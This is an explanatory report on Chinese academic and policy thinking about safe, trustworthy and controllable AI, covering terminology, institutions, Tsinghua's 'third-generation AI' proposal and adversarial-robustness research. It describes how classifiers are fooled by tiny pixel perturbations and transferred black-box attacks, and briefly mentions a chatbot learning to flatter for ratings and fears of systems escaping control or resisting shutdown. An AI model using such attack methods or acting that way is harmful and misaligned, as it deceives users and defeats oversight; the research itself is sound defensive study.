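# Chinese academic views of safe, trustworthy and controllable AI

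## The words, the people and the institutions

Chinese researchers and officials who write about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) often use the words *anquan* (安全, "safe" or "secure"), *kexin* (可信, "trustworthy") and *kekong* (可控, "controllable"). Two of these words appear in the national AI plan that the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in 2017, and a large literature on all three has developed since. Writers often mean different things by them. Some are computer scientists who think that current AI methods can never produce a trustworthy system and want to replace them. Others accept the methods and work on testing, supervision or training. A number of the country's most senior scientists fear instead that a capable enough system will escape human control entirely.

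### Three words and their English

*Anquan* is the hardest term to translate because it covers both safety, which is freedom from accidental harm, and security, which is protection against an attacker. A Chinese speaker can complain of poor *anquan* in a car whose brakes fail or in one that any thief can open. In writing about AI, the word also covers the extreme risks that English-speaking researchers call "AI safety", the cybersecurity of models, and "content security", the control of politically sensitive output, as Sheehan (2024) points out in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*. Sheehan, an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, writes "safety/security" where the meaning is ambiguous. The newsletter ChinAI does the same in the title of a translated report, *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report*.

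A translator's choice between "security" and "safety" affects what kind of document English-speaking readers expect. The title of DigiChina's *Key Chinese Think Tank's "AI Security White Paper"* (2019) suggests a document about hacking and data theft. But the passage on "security implications" opens with Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, which those readers would consider a safety topic.

Official translators face the same choice. Xinhua, the state news agency, published Xi Jinping's July 2026 speech to the World AI Conference in English, as Xi's *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), and in Chinese, as Xi's *习近平在2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议开幕式上的主旨讲话* (2026). The English version translates *anquan kekong* as "secure and controllable". Some paragraphs later, it translates *anquan, kekao, kekong* (the middle word means "reliable") as "safe, secure and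 controllable", changing *anquan* from "secure" to "safe" and omitting reliability. Xi also said that China gives equal weight to development and *anquan*. In the English version, China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development", which uses two nouns for *anquan* and omits the equal weight given to development. These changes may not be deliberate, but they mean that a count of "safety" in an English text partly reflects the translator's decisions.

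The ambiguity of *anquan* matters for a dispute about whether Chinese and foreign worries are converging. Alex Colville wrote China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) partly to argue against Sheehan's view that they are. Colville examined a March 2025 Chinese standard for generative AI that covers 31 *anquan* risks. Violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity, head the list, and Colville concludes that the Chinese state puts political security first. Sheehan had looked at the Communist Party's July 2024 decision, which includes a clause on setting up a supervision system for AI *anquan*. Sheehan takes the clause to concern large-scale threats to the public, because it appears near clauses on food and drug safety, biosecurity and disaster relief, and the decision deals with AI-generated content elsewhere. Each reading fits the text it is based on,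 since the meaning of *anquan* depends largely on the clauses around it.

*Kexin* is easier to take apart. *Ke* works like the English suffix "-able" and *xin* means "trust" or "believe". English still forces a choice, since a "trustworthy" system deserves trust while a "trusted" one merely enjoys it, and Xi's translators wrote that AI should be a "trusted tool". Among engineers the word usually refers to a system whose behaviour people can rely on and check. Wu, Huang and Gong (2020), in *Ethical Principles and Governance Technology Development of AI in China*, survey techniques for giving the public evidence of this kind, from testing a model's outputs to keeping records of its training data. (Writing in English, they list "security and privacy" and "safety and reliability" as separate principles, so Chinese researchers can certainly draw the distinction that *anquan* blurs.)

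*Kekong* combines the same *ke* with *kong*, "control", and does not specify who controls what. It may refer to people keeping control of a machine, or to a country keeping control of its chips and software.

### The 2017 plan

The State Council's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) states that China must "ensure the safe, reliable, and controllable development of AI", wording that officials have repeated since. The plan is mainly an industrial strategy, with targets for 2020 and 2025 and the aim of making China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. It justifies the requirement in a short opening passage on risk, which states that AI may change the structure of employment, disturb law and social theory, violate privacy and strain international relations.

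The words *anquan* and *kekong* appear together again in other contexts. In a passage about occupying the technological "commanding heights", the English translation refers to "secure and controllable" applications. The same phrase appears near the end, in a section on supervision, where the State Council wanted regulators to attend to employment in the near term and social ethics in the long term. Both "safe" and "secure" translate *anquan*.

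Sheehan argues that when senior leaders used the formula in later years, the context suggested national security and sovereign control over AI more than the technical safety of the systems. That reading fits the passage on commanding heights, but it fits the opening passage less well because privacy and jobs have little to do with sovereignty. The State Council seems to have wanted all of these things, and the loose wording let it ask for them without ranking them.

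The plan is more specific about research and oversight. The State Council ordered work on methods that combine data and knowledge, brain-inspired computing, interpretable machine learning, and hybrid systems in which "the human is in the loop". Most of the technical programmes that Chinese researchers now propose as routes to trustworthy AI appear in that list. For oversight, the plan called for accountability at the design stage, testing and certification, and evaluators to assess a system's complexity, risk, uncertainty and interpretability. China was to have "AI security assessment and control capabilities" by 2025. The plan also named "robot alienation" among the problems that countries should study together, though the passage contains no explanation of the term.

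### Academicians and how they reach policy makers

Many of the people in this debate are academicians (*yuanshi*, 院士), elected members of the Chinese Academy of Sciences or the Chinese Academy of Engineering. The Academy of Sciences' members form its Academic Divisions (CASAD). CASAD's *Overview* describes membership as the highest academic honour in science and technology, conferred by the state for life, with elections every two years. Wang (2025) reported in China Daily that the November 2025 elections added 144 domestic academicians across the two bodies, and put the Academy of Sciences' domestic membership at 908. Most academicians work in fields far from AI, but the title gives a computer scientist a standing with officials that a long list of publications would not.

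In its *History*, CASAD calls itself the state's highest advisory body on science and technology. It organises members to write advice on development plans and major technical decisions. The Academy of Sciences received the official designation "National S&T Think Tank" in 2025, and CAS (2026) lists a series called Consultation Proposals from CAS Members among the products it now intends to build up.

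Academicians also speak to leaders directly. The Politburo, the Party's top decision-making group, holds regular study sessions with outside experts, and Zheng Nanning lectured on AI at one in April 2025. Geopolitechs' *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study* identifies him as an academician of the Chinese Academy of Engineering.

Sheehan observes that academics tend to fill the government's advisory bodies in China, whereas company executives often dominate arguments over AI policy in the United States. The 2017 plan provided for an AI Strategy Advisory Committee. Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua University, chaired the science ministry's expert committee on AI governance when it published a set of ethical norms in 2021. One of the norms was that AI should always remain under human control. Two years later Xi put almost the same words into China's Global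 AI Governance Initiative, though the order of events does not prove that the committee persuaded him.

The Party and the government also influence academics. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) note in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that university presidents are generally Party officials, and research priorities stay in line with national goals. After the 2025 elections, Li Xiaohong, president of the Academy of Engineering, said the selection had emphasised national strategic needs (Li and Li, 2025, *Academicians pledge to advance scientific innovation*). In an older article by He Tao for the news site SciDev.Net, a vice-minister of science and technology admitted that advisers had to shape their reports to policy makers' tastes or risk being ignored. Academicians' official advice is therefore imperfect evidence of their private beliefs.

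### Research centres and standards bodies

Tsinghua University in Beijing is home to the group that proposed "third-generation AI", which would combine knowledge with data, and to Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Peking University has alignment researchers, and a team there found that a single question about paths in a tree could make DeepSeek's R1 model reason endlessly, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. The Chinese Academy of Sciences elects members and also runs research institutes, including the Institute of Automation, where Zeng Yi is a professor working on brain-inspired AI and its ethics. Shanghai AI Laboratory is a younger, state-affiliated centre that Sheehan ranks among the country's most prolific producers of technical safety research. Its director, Zhou Bowen, briefed Shanghai's Party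 leadership on AI in August 2026, according to Yicai's *陈吉宁：强化基础研究和关键核心技术突破，加大人工智能基础理论攻关* (2026).

Tsinghua and Shanghai AI Laboratory also belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network that began work in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Singer and colleagues found that its main function was to represent China abroad. Unlike those institutes, it did not appear to be set up to test models itself, although several of its members test them.

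TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, drafts most of China's AI safety standards. It sits under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, call it China's most influential AI standards body. Older documents, such as its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), use its former name, the National Information Security Standardization Technical Committee. Standards for AI as a technology, including its terminology, are written by SC42, the AI subcommittee of the national information technology committee, TC28.

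The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry rather than a standards committee, publishes reports and tests models. According to ChinAI, one CAICT report described a Chinese reasoning model whose rate of harmful output rose by 200 per cent when testers tried to manipulate it. The same people are involved in several of these institutions. The newsletter AI Safety in China lists Zhou Bowen as chair of a group that first met in March 2026, with vice-chairs from CAICT, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and two cybersecurity centres.

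### Technical terms

AI research has two old traditions. Symbolic AI reasons with explicit symbols and rules that people have written down or extracted as knowledge. For example, a medical program might contain the rule that fever with a stiff neck calls for a meningitis test. Connectionist AI learns from data by adjusting the weights of a neural network, which are the numbers that set how strongly its units affect one another. A network trained on thousands of labelled scans can recognise a tumour even though nobody has written a rule for doing so. Deep learning, the connectionist approach behind today's chatbots, uses networks with many layers.

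Robustness is how well a system keeps working when its inputs are unusual or deliberately altered. Wu and colleagues describe an attacker who changes a street photograph too slightly for a person to see, so that the network no longer detects the pedestrians. Researchers call such an input an adversarial example. Interpretability is how well people can understand why a model produced an output. For example, a group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and other institutes used a decision tree, a simple branching model, to explain each prediction of a far more complex image classifier.

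Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers, its users or humanity intend. A chatbot is misaligned if its developers wanted it to inform people but it learns to flatter them because flattery earns high ratings. A corrigible system lets people correct it, change it or shut it down. A corrigible warehouse robot, for example, stops when the operator presses the button, even with a delivery half finished. In practice, a system can have one of these properties and lack another. A network may withstand every doctored image and still pursue the wrong goal, and an engineer may understand why a system did something but have no means of stopping it.

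### Where the views part

In this report, "Chinese" refers to work by researchers at Chinese institutions, and "Western" to work by researchers mainly in North America and Europe. Researchers within each group disagree. At the 2024 World AI Conference Gao Wen, a dean at Peking University, described human-level general AI as a distant possibility, while Yao and Zhou called for an urgent shift of research towards safety. Yao has also written on extreme risks with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known Western scientists in the field. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* stresses that many Chinese warnings come from speeches given in Chinese to Chinese audiences, with no promotion abroad.

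The deepest disagreement is about where the danger comes from. If it comes from deep learning itself, because networks pick up patterns without understanding them, better methods should remove much of it. But if it comes from capability, better methods could increase it. People who blame attackers or careless operators will look for other solutions. Depending largely on the diagnosis, control might require a new architecture, a mathematical proof, a person with authority to intervene, or a machine that accepts correction.

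Keeping AI under control also leaves open whose values it should serve. Xi wants "humanity's common values" to shape AI, Chinese standards put core socialist values first, a company may care mostly about its users, and a few researchers want machines to develop values of their own. A regulator with a limited number of testers also has to set priorities, deciding how many should look for forbidden political content, how many for cameras that miss pedestrians, and how many for early signs that a system would resist being switched off.

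## Third-generation AI, which combines knowledge with data

Zhang, Zhu and Su (2020), the Tsinghua researchers who proposed "third-generation AI", argued in *Toward the third generation of artificial intelligence* that deep learning is fragile because of the way it learns, and that neither deep learning nor symbolic AI can reach true human intelligence alone. They call symbolic AI the first generation and connectionist AI the second, and the third would combine the two. Zhang Bo, the senior author, born in 1935, is an academician of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. According to Du, who scripted a 2024 video about Zhang for the state broadcaster CGTN, he was one of the first scientists in China to study AI, in 1978.

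The paper calls for technology that is safe (*anquan*), trustworthy (*kexin*), reliable (*kekao*) and extensible to new tasks. It omits "controllable" (*kekong*), the last word of the official formula of 2017. It considers whether a system gives the right answers and whether people can see how it reached them, but not whether anyone could stop it.

### How a mountain becomes a dog

Training a neural network is a way of estimating an unknown function. Suppose there is some true relation between photographs and the things they show. The trainer has a data set D of photographs x with correct labels y. As the network's weights θ vary, it can compute many different functions, and training picks the one with the lowest average error:

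$$f^* = \arg\min_{f_\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_D\,[\,l(f_\theta(x),\,y)\,]$$

Here l, the loss, measures how far the network's answer is from the label. In theory, f* will approach the true relation as examples accumulate, but Zhang and colleagues point out that this depends on three assumptions: the designer chooses the loss and the structure of the network independently of the data, the number of examples is huge (strictly, it tends to infinity), and the examples are complete and free of noise.

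The paper credits this theory with real successes. On ImageNet, a standard library of 14 million pictures, the error rate of the best programs fell from about 50 per cent in 2011 to 3.57 per cent in 2015, below the human rate of 5.1 per cent. But real-world data are always incomplete and noisy, which makes the choice of network matter a great deal. A network that is too simple misses the pattern, and one that is too complex learns the noise along with it. Engineers have ways to correct for excess complexity, but with poor data even a corrected network does badly on new cases.

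The paper's main example is a photograph of the Alps, which Inception v3, a well-known image classifier, labelled correctly with 94.39 per cent confidence. The Tsinghua group then altered the photograph in ten rounds. In each round, they left the model's weights alone and calculated how to shift the pixels slightly to increase its error, much as engineers calculate how to change the weights to reduce error during training. A "momentum" term carried over some of the direction of earlier rounds, which keeps the search from stalling. The altered photograph still looked like the Alps to a person, but Inception v3 labelled it a dog with 99.99 per cent confidence.

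The authors think the problem lies partly in imperfect data and partly in what networks learn, which is fragments that recur in many pictures but have no meaning of their own. In another network, VGG-16, they examined unit 147 in one of the later layers. This unit helped the network to recognise birds and responded most strongly to a small patch on the bird's head. It also responded to similar patches in doctored pictures of people, beer bottles and horses, so the network labelled these pictures as birds.

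Bad data is the weaker of the two explanations. Training minimises the average error, and an adversarial example is a deliberately chosen exception to the average. A network could be right about nearly every photograph anyone will ever take, and each of those photographs could still have an altered copy that the network gets wrong. More and cleaner photographs would not necessarily help with the copies. Xinhua's *Chinese university aims to bring trust, resilience to next-generation AI* (2019), a report on the group's plans, explains that robustness is harder to achieve than a low average error because it depends on the worst case. The bird unit explains the failures better, because a detector of fragments will respond wherever an attacker plants the fragment. However, it is one unit in one network, and we cannot tell from it how much of what networks learn is like this.

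### Four elements and three designs

Zhang and colleagues base their remedy on a comparison of two game-playing programs. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, used knowledge, algorithms and computing power. Its makers drew rules from 700,000 games by masters, tuned 6,000 parameters while masters played against it, and used a machine that could examine 200 million moves a second. AlphaGo, the Google program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used data instead of knowledge, along with algorithms and computing power. A later version learned by playing on the order of a hundred million games against itself. Zhang and colleagues count only some 30 million games played by people in the whole history of Go. Third-generation AI would combine knowledge, data, algorithms and computing power. Zhang and colleagues argue that background knowledge lets a system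 learn from few examples and apply what it learns in new fields.

They offer three designs. One of them, the dual-space model, imitates the brain. It processes sights and sounds in a continuous space of vectors (lists of numbers), much as human perception does, and handles knowledge and reasoning in a discrete space of symbols. The hard part is "raising", their term for getting from the numbers in an image to symbols such as "leg", "head" and "tail", with knowledge guiding the search.

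Proponents of third-generation AI look to Watson, the IBM system that won the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, for the symbolic half. Watson had access to text equivalent to 200 million printed pages. For each question it produced about a hundred candidate answers, gathered evidence for each one, scored the evidence partly by the reliability of its source, and ranked the answers by confidence. It used up to a hundred methods of reasoning. Older symbolic systems were bad at extracting structured knowledge from untidy text automatically and at reasoning with knowledge that might be wrong, but Watson's builders had found ways to do both.

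The paper argues that a machine can learn some concepts, such as "eating" or "sleeping", only by interacting with the world, not by looking at things. The dual-space model therefore also includes reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and learns from the rewards. The paper acknowledges that this works best in games, where the rules are clear and data are easy to obtain, and that performance often drops sharply when information is incomplete.

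The single-space model keeps all the processing in vectors, where computers are fast, and turns symbols into numbers. One way to do this, called skip-gram, gives each word w a vector and adjusts the vectors until words predict their neighbours well. The probability of finding the word c near the word w is

$$p(c \mid w) = \frac{e^{\,v_c \cdot v_w}}{\sum_{c'} e^{\,v_{c'} \cdot v_w}}$$

The product in the numerator is large when the two vectors point in similar directions. Words that appear in similar contexts therefore end up near each other, so the distance between words roughly measures how similar their meanings are. The paper calls the result a "quasi-semantic" space because words lose much of their meaning in the conversion.

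Engineers can also use probability to add knowledge to a single-space system. In Bayesian learning, the probability of a hypothesis h after seeing data d is proportional to p(d|h) × p(h), or how well h predicts the data multiplied by how plausible h was beforehand. Engineers can put what they already know into p(h). The method also estimates how far to trust each answer. Inception v3 lacked a reliable estimate of this kind when it wrongly identified a dog with 99.99 per cent confidence.

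The group tried the single-space approach on questions from school textbooks. One question was how many types of layer lie beneath the continental crust, and it came with a diagram and a passage about the movement of tectonic plates. The system picked out keywords such as "crust", found the matching regions of the diagram and merged everything into one vector. It then compared this vector with those for the options "1", "2" and "3", and chose "2". The group reports that the state of the art was only slightly better than guessing on multiple-choice questions of this kind.

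The triple-space model combines the other two designs. It has feature vectors at the bottom, quasi-semantic vectors in the middle and symbols at the top, and information passes both up and down. The model is more a research strategy than a detailed design. Zhang and colleagues recommend it because they are unsure which route will work and want to pursue both at once. Scientists know too little about the brain to be confident of copying it, and nobody can say how much deep learning would improve with better algorithms.

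### From grounded symbols to trust

The paper's claim about trust depends on an old puzzle that the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called the symbol grounding problem. A program that contains the rule "dogs have tails" can draw correct conclusions from it without any connection to dogs or tails. The meaning, which Zhang and colleagues call "parasitic", is in the heads of the people who wrote the rule. A child who has watched and touched dogs has a concept with "intrinsic" meaning. Zhang and colleagues hold that deriving a machine's basic symbols from its own perception would solve the problems of interpretability and robustness at the root.

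The argument is not set out in steps, but it seems to require four. First, a machine has to be able to acquire concepts from its own experience. Second, for people to follow its reasoning, those concepts have to match human ones. Third, for the system to be robust, the concepts have to be stable, meaning that an invisible change to a picture does not alter which of them apply. Fourth, the machine has to detect them reliably.

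The evidence that machines can acquire concepts in this way is partial. The group trained a six-layer network on simple pictures of people, cars, elephants and birds, with a constraint that forced it to keep only the most representative features. Some units in the output layer came to respond to a whole face or to the outline of a car, an elephant or a bird, which is a clear advance on responding to a patch of a bird's head. But the network did not find the parts and sub-parts of objects, which the theory requires because the machine is supposed to build "dog" out of legs, a head and a tail.

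The paper says it is uncertain whether the meanings a machine forms by interacting with its surroundings would be the same as the ones people form through perception. A car with radar, for example, might sort objects by how they reflect radio waves. These categories would come from the car's own experience and be useful to it, but a passenger could not understand them. Grounding alone therefore does not make a machine interpretable. The designer also has to steer it towards human categories, and the paper's use of knowledge as a guide can be read as a proposal for doing that.

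Stability is the strongest of the four steps, because an invisible change to a photograph of a dog or a mountain does not change whether the thing pictured has a tail.

The Alps photograph shows why reliable detection is also a problem for the dual-space model, which probably still needs a neural network to detect a tail from the pixels. An attacker who can make a network detect a dog that isn't there can presumably do the same with a tail. The symbolic half would then make valid inferences from a false premise. Zhang and colleagues could answer that the attacker's job has become much harder, because triggering one label is no longer enough. The picture has to yield legs, a head and a tail in a plausible arrangement, and nothing that contradicts them, such as a glacier where the dog's back should be. This is a good argument that an experiment could test, but the paper contains no such experiment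 because nobody had built a complete dual-space system to attack. The group's own defences against adversarial examples, which did well in competitions, are improvements to ordinary deep learning.

The history of symbolic AI also gives reason for caution, because symbols have a better record of making systems understandable than of making them robust. The authors themselves say that symbolic methods were easy to understand but could solve only well-defined problems in structured settings with complete information. People could read the rules of an expert system, a program that applied specialists' knowledge, and see exactly why it failed when a case fell outside them.

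### Forerunners and funding

Other Chinese researchers had proposed combining knowledge with data before 2020. Pan Yunhe, an academician of engineering and former president of Zhejiang University, published an article on "AI 2.0" in 2016. The next year, Zhuang, Wu, Pan and colleagues (2017) concluded in their review *Challenges and opportunities* that machine learning combined with human knowledge could produce explainable, robust and general AI. They expected AI to move from models that learn only from data to models that also follow structured logical rules, and from systems built for one task to systems that learn from experience in general settings.

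So the Zhejiang programme had already combined the two properties that the Tsinghua group wanted, though for a somewhat different purpose. The Zhejiang researchers wanted to turn big data into structured knowledge so that society could make better decisions, while Zhang's group presented its work mainly as a way to fix unreliable systems. The Zhejiang researchers also had a looser idea of knowledge. In the Chinese abstract, Zhuang and colleagues write of common-sense assumptions and "implicit intuition", which is hard to imagine as a set of symbols.

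The State Council's plan, which also called for such methods, appeared a few months after the review. In May 2019, Zhang announced a programme on third-generation AI at Tsinghua, at the opening of a centre for fundamental theory directed by Zhu Jun. Zhang told Xinhua that Tsinghua researchers had been discussing the subject since 2014. So the idea may well have developed independently in both places. Zhang said that the next generation of AI had to be more comprehensible and more robust if it was to work in settings where safety was critical. Zhu warned that progress in basic theory was hard to predict.

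The National Natural Science Foundation of China, the main public funder of basic research, supported the 2020 paper through an international cooperation grant. In 2022 the foundation opened a major research plan for explainable and general "next-generation" AI methods.

### After large language models

Tang Jie, another Tsinghua professor, took the opposite approach in 2019, the year Zhang's centre opened. His laboratory was internationally known for its work on knowledge graphs, which store facts as explicit links between named things. That year it paused this work, and everyone in it moved to large neural models. Tang described this change at a summit in Beijing in January 2026, which ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) translates in abridged form. By then Zhipu, which Tang had founded in 2019 on the university's research, was one of China's leading AI developers.

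Tang's success points to the main objection to third-generation AI. Zhang and colleagues expected several abilities to depend on knowledge that someone would have to represent explicitly, and they compared building a usable store of common sense to the Manhattan Project. Large language models have since acquired a great deal of common sense by predicting the next word in ordinary text, without anyone writing it down as rules. They translate well and answer the kind of questions about diagrams that the Tsinghua system could barely answer. The paper mentions models with hundreds of billions of parameters only as a concern, because with limited data many such models would perform equally well in training but differ widely on new cases. Zhang and colleagues did not foresee that larger models trained on far more text would supply so much of what they thought was missing.

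In the paper's defense, it never ruled this out. It says that the single-space model, which starts from deep learning, could lead to the third generation if researchers made it interpretable and robust. A large language model is roughly a single-space system on an enormous scale, and it learns from text, which the paper treats as the natural source of knowledge. This defense is fair, but if both a hybrid system and a pure neural network would confirm the theory, hardly any result could count against it. The abstract's bolder claim, that neither tradition can reach true intelligence alone, could be shown to be wrong, and it looks less secure now than it did in 2020.

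The better reply is that the paper was mainly about trust, and that ability has never been good evidence of trustworthiness. Image classifiers had already outperformed people on ImageNet when the Tsinghua group altered a picture of the Alps so that a classifier labelled it a dog. Reasoning models are far more capable than those classifiers, yet a single question could still trap DeepSeek's R1. Models have not automatically become interpretable as they have grown, either. Tang, who has good reason to be proud of large models, said that machines still have to be taught to explain their outputs.

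Explicit rules have also returned in the training of neural models, a use the paper does not discuss. After users complained to Tang's team that its GLM-4.5 model could not program a playable version of the video game *Plants vs. Zombies* from a single request, the team collected many programming environments and used them for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method, a model writes code, ordinary software runs it, and the result determines the reward. All the learning takes place in the network, but compilers and tests, which follow rules that people wrote, determine whether the code is correct.

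Zhang seems to have changed his emphasis more than his theory. The CGTN video of October 2024 opens with the same four elements, data, knowledge, computing power and algorithms, and then discusses how China can advance when computing power is scarce. The wording is Du's, so it is only weak evidence of Zhang's views. A shortage of computing power gives knowledge a practical appeal that it did not have in the 2020 paper, which credited it with reducing the number of examples needed and did not mention a shortage of chips.

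In January 2026 Zhang gave the closing talk at the summit where Tang spoke. He said that machines had already become "functional" subjects, able to act usefully on people's behalf, but that making machines that can bear responsibility, the next step, was technically very difficult. He questioned whether people were a high enough standard for machines to align with, and said that people fear conscious machines most. He thought that the people who build and use AI needed governance more than the machines did. In 2020 he and his co-authors had traced the trouble to the theory of learning and hardly mentioned the people involved. Nothing he said in 2026 withdrew that diagnosis. He also said that he had strongly opposed his students' starting companies until large language models appeared, and now thought that the best of them should. He had opened a centre for fundamental theory seven years earlier,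 but had evidently decided that the existing technology was good enough to build on.

### A test from mathematics

Mathematics is an unusually clean test of the theory because it requires both invention and proof. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the American company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's language model, Claude, as Understanding AI (November 2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step against the rules of logic. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

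People who believe in scale can cite the discovery as support for their view. The dual-space model assigns reasoning to its symbolic half, but a neural network trained largely on text did much of the reasoning in this case, on one of the hardest problems in mathematics. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Neural models can also do new mathematics without Lean. OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by one of its models in October 2026, and only about 45 per cent came with code that a computer could check, according to *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena Project, November 2026).

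Zhang's side can cite the trust placed in the proof as support. The Lean community could certify a proof of that length within a day because a symbolic program had checked it, and no test of Claude's general reliability could have given the same assurance. Lean is about as pure an example of first-generation AI as exists. It works with explicit rules and comes with Mathlib, a large library of definitions and theorems that mathematicians have formalized over many years. Mathematics written by AI can contain errors. OpenAI withdrew three of its manuscripts a day after posting them because of a mistaken sign, as Retraction Watch (October 2026) reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*. Lean would normally reject a fully formal proof with a wrong sign.

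The two traditions worked together, though in a different way from the one the paper proposed. Zhang and colleagues wanted a single system whose symbols grow out of perception, whereas Claude and Lean are separate programs and neither needs perception. Lean's symbols have the "parasitic" meaning that Zhang and colleagues hoped to overcome. Lean can establish that a proof supports a statement, but people still have to confirm that the statement, as written in Lean, is the one Riemann had in mind. The checking was still reliable, which suggests that grounding matters less for trust than Zhang and colleagues believed, at least in a field where people have already agreed on the definitions.

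The proof also shows that a proof can be entirely symbolic and completely reliable while almost nobody knows why it works, contrary to the paper's expectation that reliability and understanding would come together. All 17 million lines are open to inspection, but reading one line a second without sleeping would take more than six months. A 76,000-line version appeared five days later and passed the computer checks that Michael Rubinstein (November 2026) describes in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Reading it at the same speed would take 21 hours, and understanding it would take far longer. Such a proof may be enough for an engineer who needs a *kexin* component, though it may disappoint a mathematician.

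It is unclear how far the result carries over to the photograph of the Alps. Mathematics has complete information and exact rules, the conditions under which Zhang and colleagues said that symbolic AI already succeeds. A car's camera has no equivalent of Lean. To build one, somebody would have to state exactly which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian. Researchers turned to networks that learn from examples because nobody could do this.

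## Robustness and interpretability research

Although computer vision has no equivalent of the proof assistant Lean, engineers can count how often a classifier misses a pedestrian, fix what they can and count again. Many Chinese researchers pursue trustworthy (*kexin*) AI in this way. They rarely defend the approach in general terms, so support for it comes mostly from their experiments. Its main advantage is that it applies to systems people already use. The Tsinghua group that proposed third-generation AI did some of the best-known work of this kind between 2017 and 2020, while also planning a better approach.

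### Attacks that carry over between models

Researchers classify attackers by what they know about the model. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can calculate which changes to a picture will most increase the model's error. A black-box attacker has no access to the weights, but can alter a picture to fool another model and then use it against the target. This often works, especially when the two models are similar.

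Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, measured the effect of adversarial attacks on 10,000 photographs from ImageNet. Inception v3, the classifier in the Alps example, labelled 76.7 per cent of the unaltered photographs correctly. The researchers then altered the photographs using a different network, Inception v4, changing no pixel by more than 16 steps on a 256-step brightness scale, and Inception v3's accuracy fell to 41.0 per cent. It fell to 14.4 per cent when they used Inception v3 itself to create the attacks, so a company that keeps its model's weights secret reduces the danger but does not remove it.

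### Cleaning the picture

An attacker adds noise to a picture, so an obvious defence is to remove the noise before the picture reaches the classifier. Liao and colleagues trained a second network, a denoiser, to do this. At first they wanted the cleaned picture x̂ to match the original x as closely as possible, pixel by pixel:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert$$

Against the stronger white-box attacks, this denoiser removed more than half of the noise, but the classifier's accuracy fell from 14.4 to 13.8 per cent. The group measured the disturbance at each layer of the classifier and found that the remaining noise grew from layer to layer. Near the top, it was almost as large as it was without denoising.

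They therefore changed what the denoiser had to match:

$$L = \lVert f_l(\hat{x}) - f_l(x) \rVert$$

Here f_l(x) is the response of a layer l near the top of the classifier. Any amount of noise can now remain in the pixels, provided that the classifier responds as it would to the original. The group trained the new denoiser on 30,000 photographs, each doctored in seven ways. The version that matched the scores just before the final answer raised accuracy to 69.2 per cent under the stronger white-box attacks and 72.2 per cent under the black-box ones, and lowered it by only half a percentage point on untouched photographs. The leading rival defence for large images, which trains the classifier itself on doctored photographs, reached 58.0 and 62.0 per cent and needed 1.2 million photographs.

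The successful denoiser produced images with more noise than the attacked ones, because it removed some of the attacker's noise and added helpful noise of its own. The benefit also transferred between models, much as attacks do. A denoiser trained with Inception v3 raised the accuracy of another classifier, ResNet, from 38.4 to 71.7 per cent. It also worked on 250 kinds of object that the group had left out of its training.

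In 2017 Google Brain, then a Google AI laboratory, organised a competition in which 107 teams entered defences and the organisers ran 156 attacks against them. The Tsinghua denoiser won with a score of 0.953, against 0.924 for the runner-up, and ran more than twice as fast. Zhang Bo and colleagues add that it won another contest in Las Vegas in 2018.

Liao and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their "white-box" attackers knew about the classifier but not the denoiser. Such attacks are usually called "oblivious". A denoiser is also a neural network, so an attacker who knows about it can treat it and the classifier as a single network and look for weaknesses in the whole. The competition did not test this either, because the organisers ran the same attacks against every entry.

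### Networks that disagree about wrong answers

An ensemble averages the predictions of several networks, but an image that fools one network will often fool the others, which limits the safety gained by averaging. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) aimed to make the networks less alike while keeping each one accurate. They trained all the networks to predict the correct label but to assign different probabilities to the wrong ones.

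Suppose three networks classify a photograph of a dog, and each gives "dog" a probability of 0.7. The first divides the remaining 0.3 among car, frog and ship, the second among plane, truck and cat, and the third among bird, deer and horse. An attacker has to give a wrong label the highest average probability. The easiest way to fool the first network may be to push it towards "frog", but the other two give "frog" almost no probability, so the same change to the picture is likely to push them towards other labels or not move them at all. The errors are then spread across different labels, and "dog" still has the highest average.

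To measure this disagreement, Pang and colleagues take each network's list of probabilities, delete the entry for the correct label, and scale what remains to length 1. These lists form the columns of a matrix M, and the diversity of the ensemble is

$$\mathrm{ED} = \det(M^{\top} M)$$

This is the square of the volume that the columns span. It is 0 if two networks divide their leftover probability in the same proportions, and 1 if no two networks share a wrong label. For each picture, training minimises

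$$\sum_{k} L_k \;-\; \alpha\, H(F) \;-\; \beta \log(\mathrm{ED})$$

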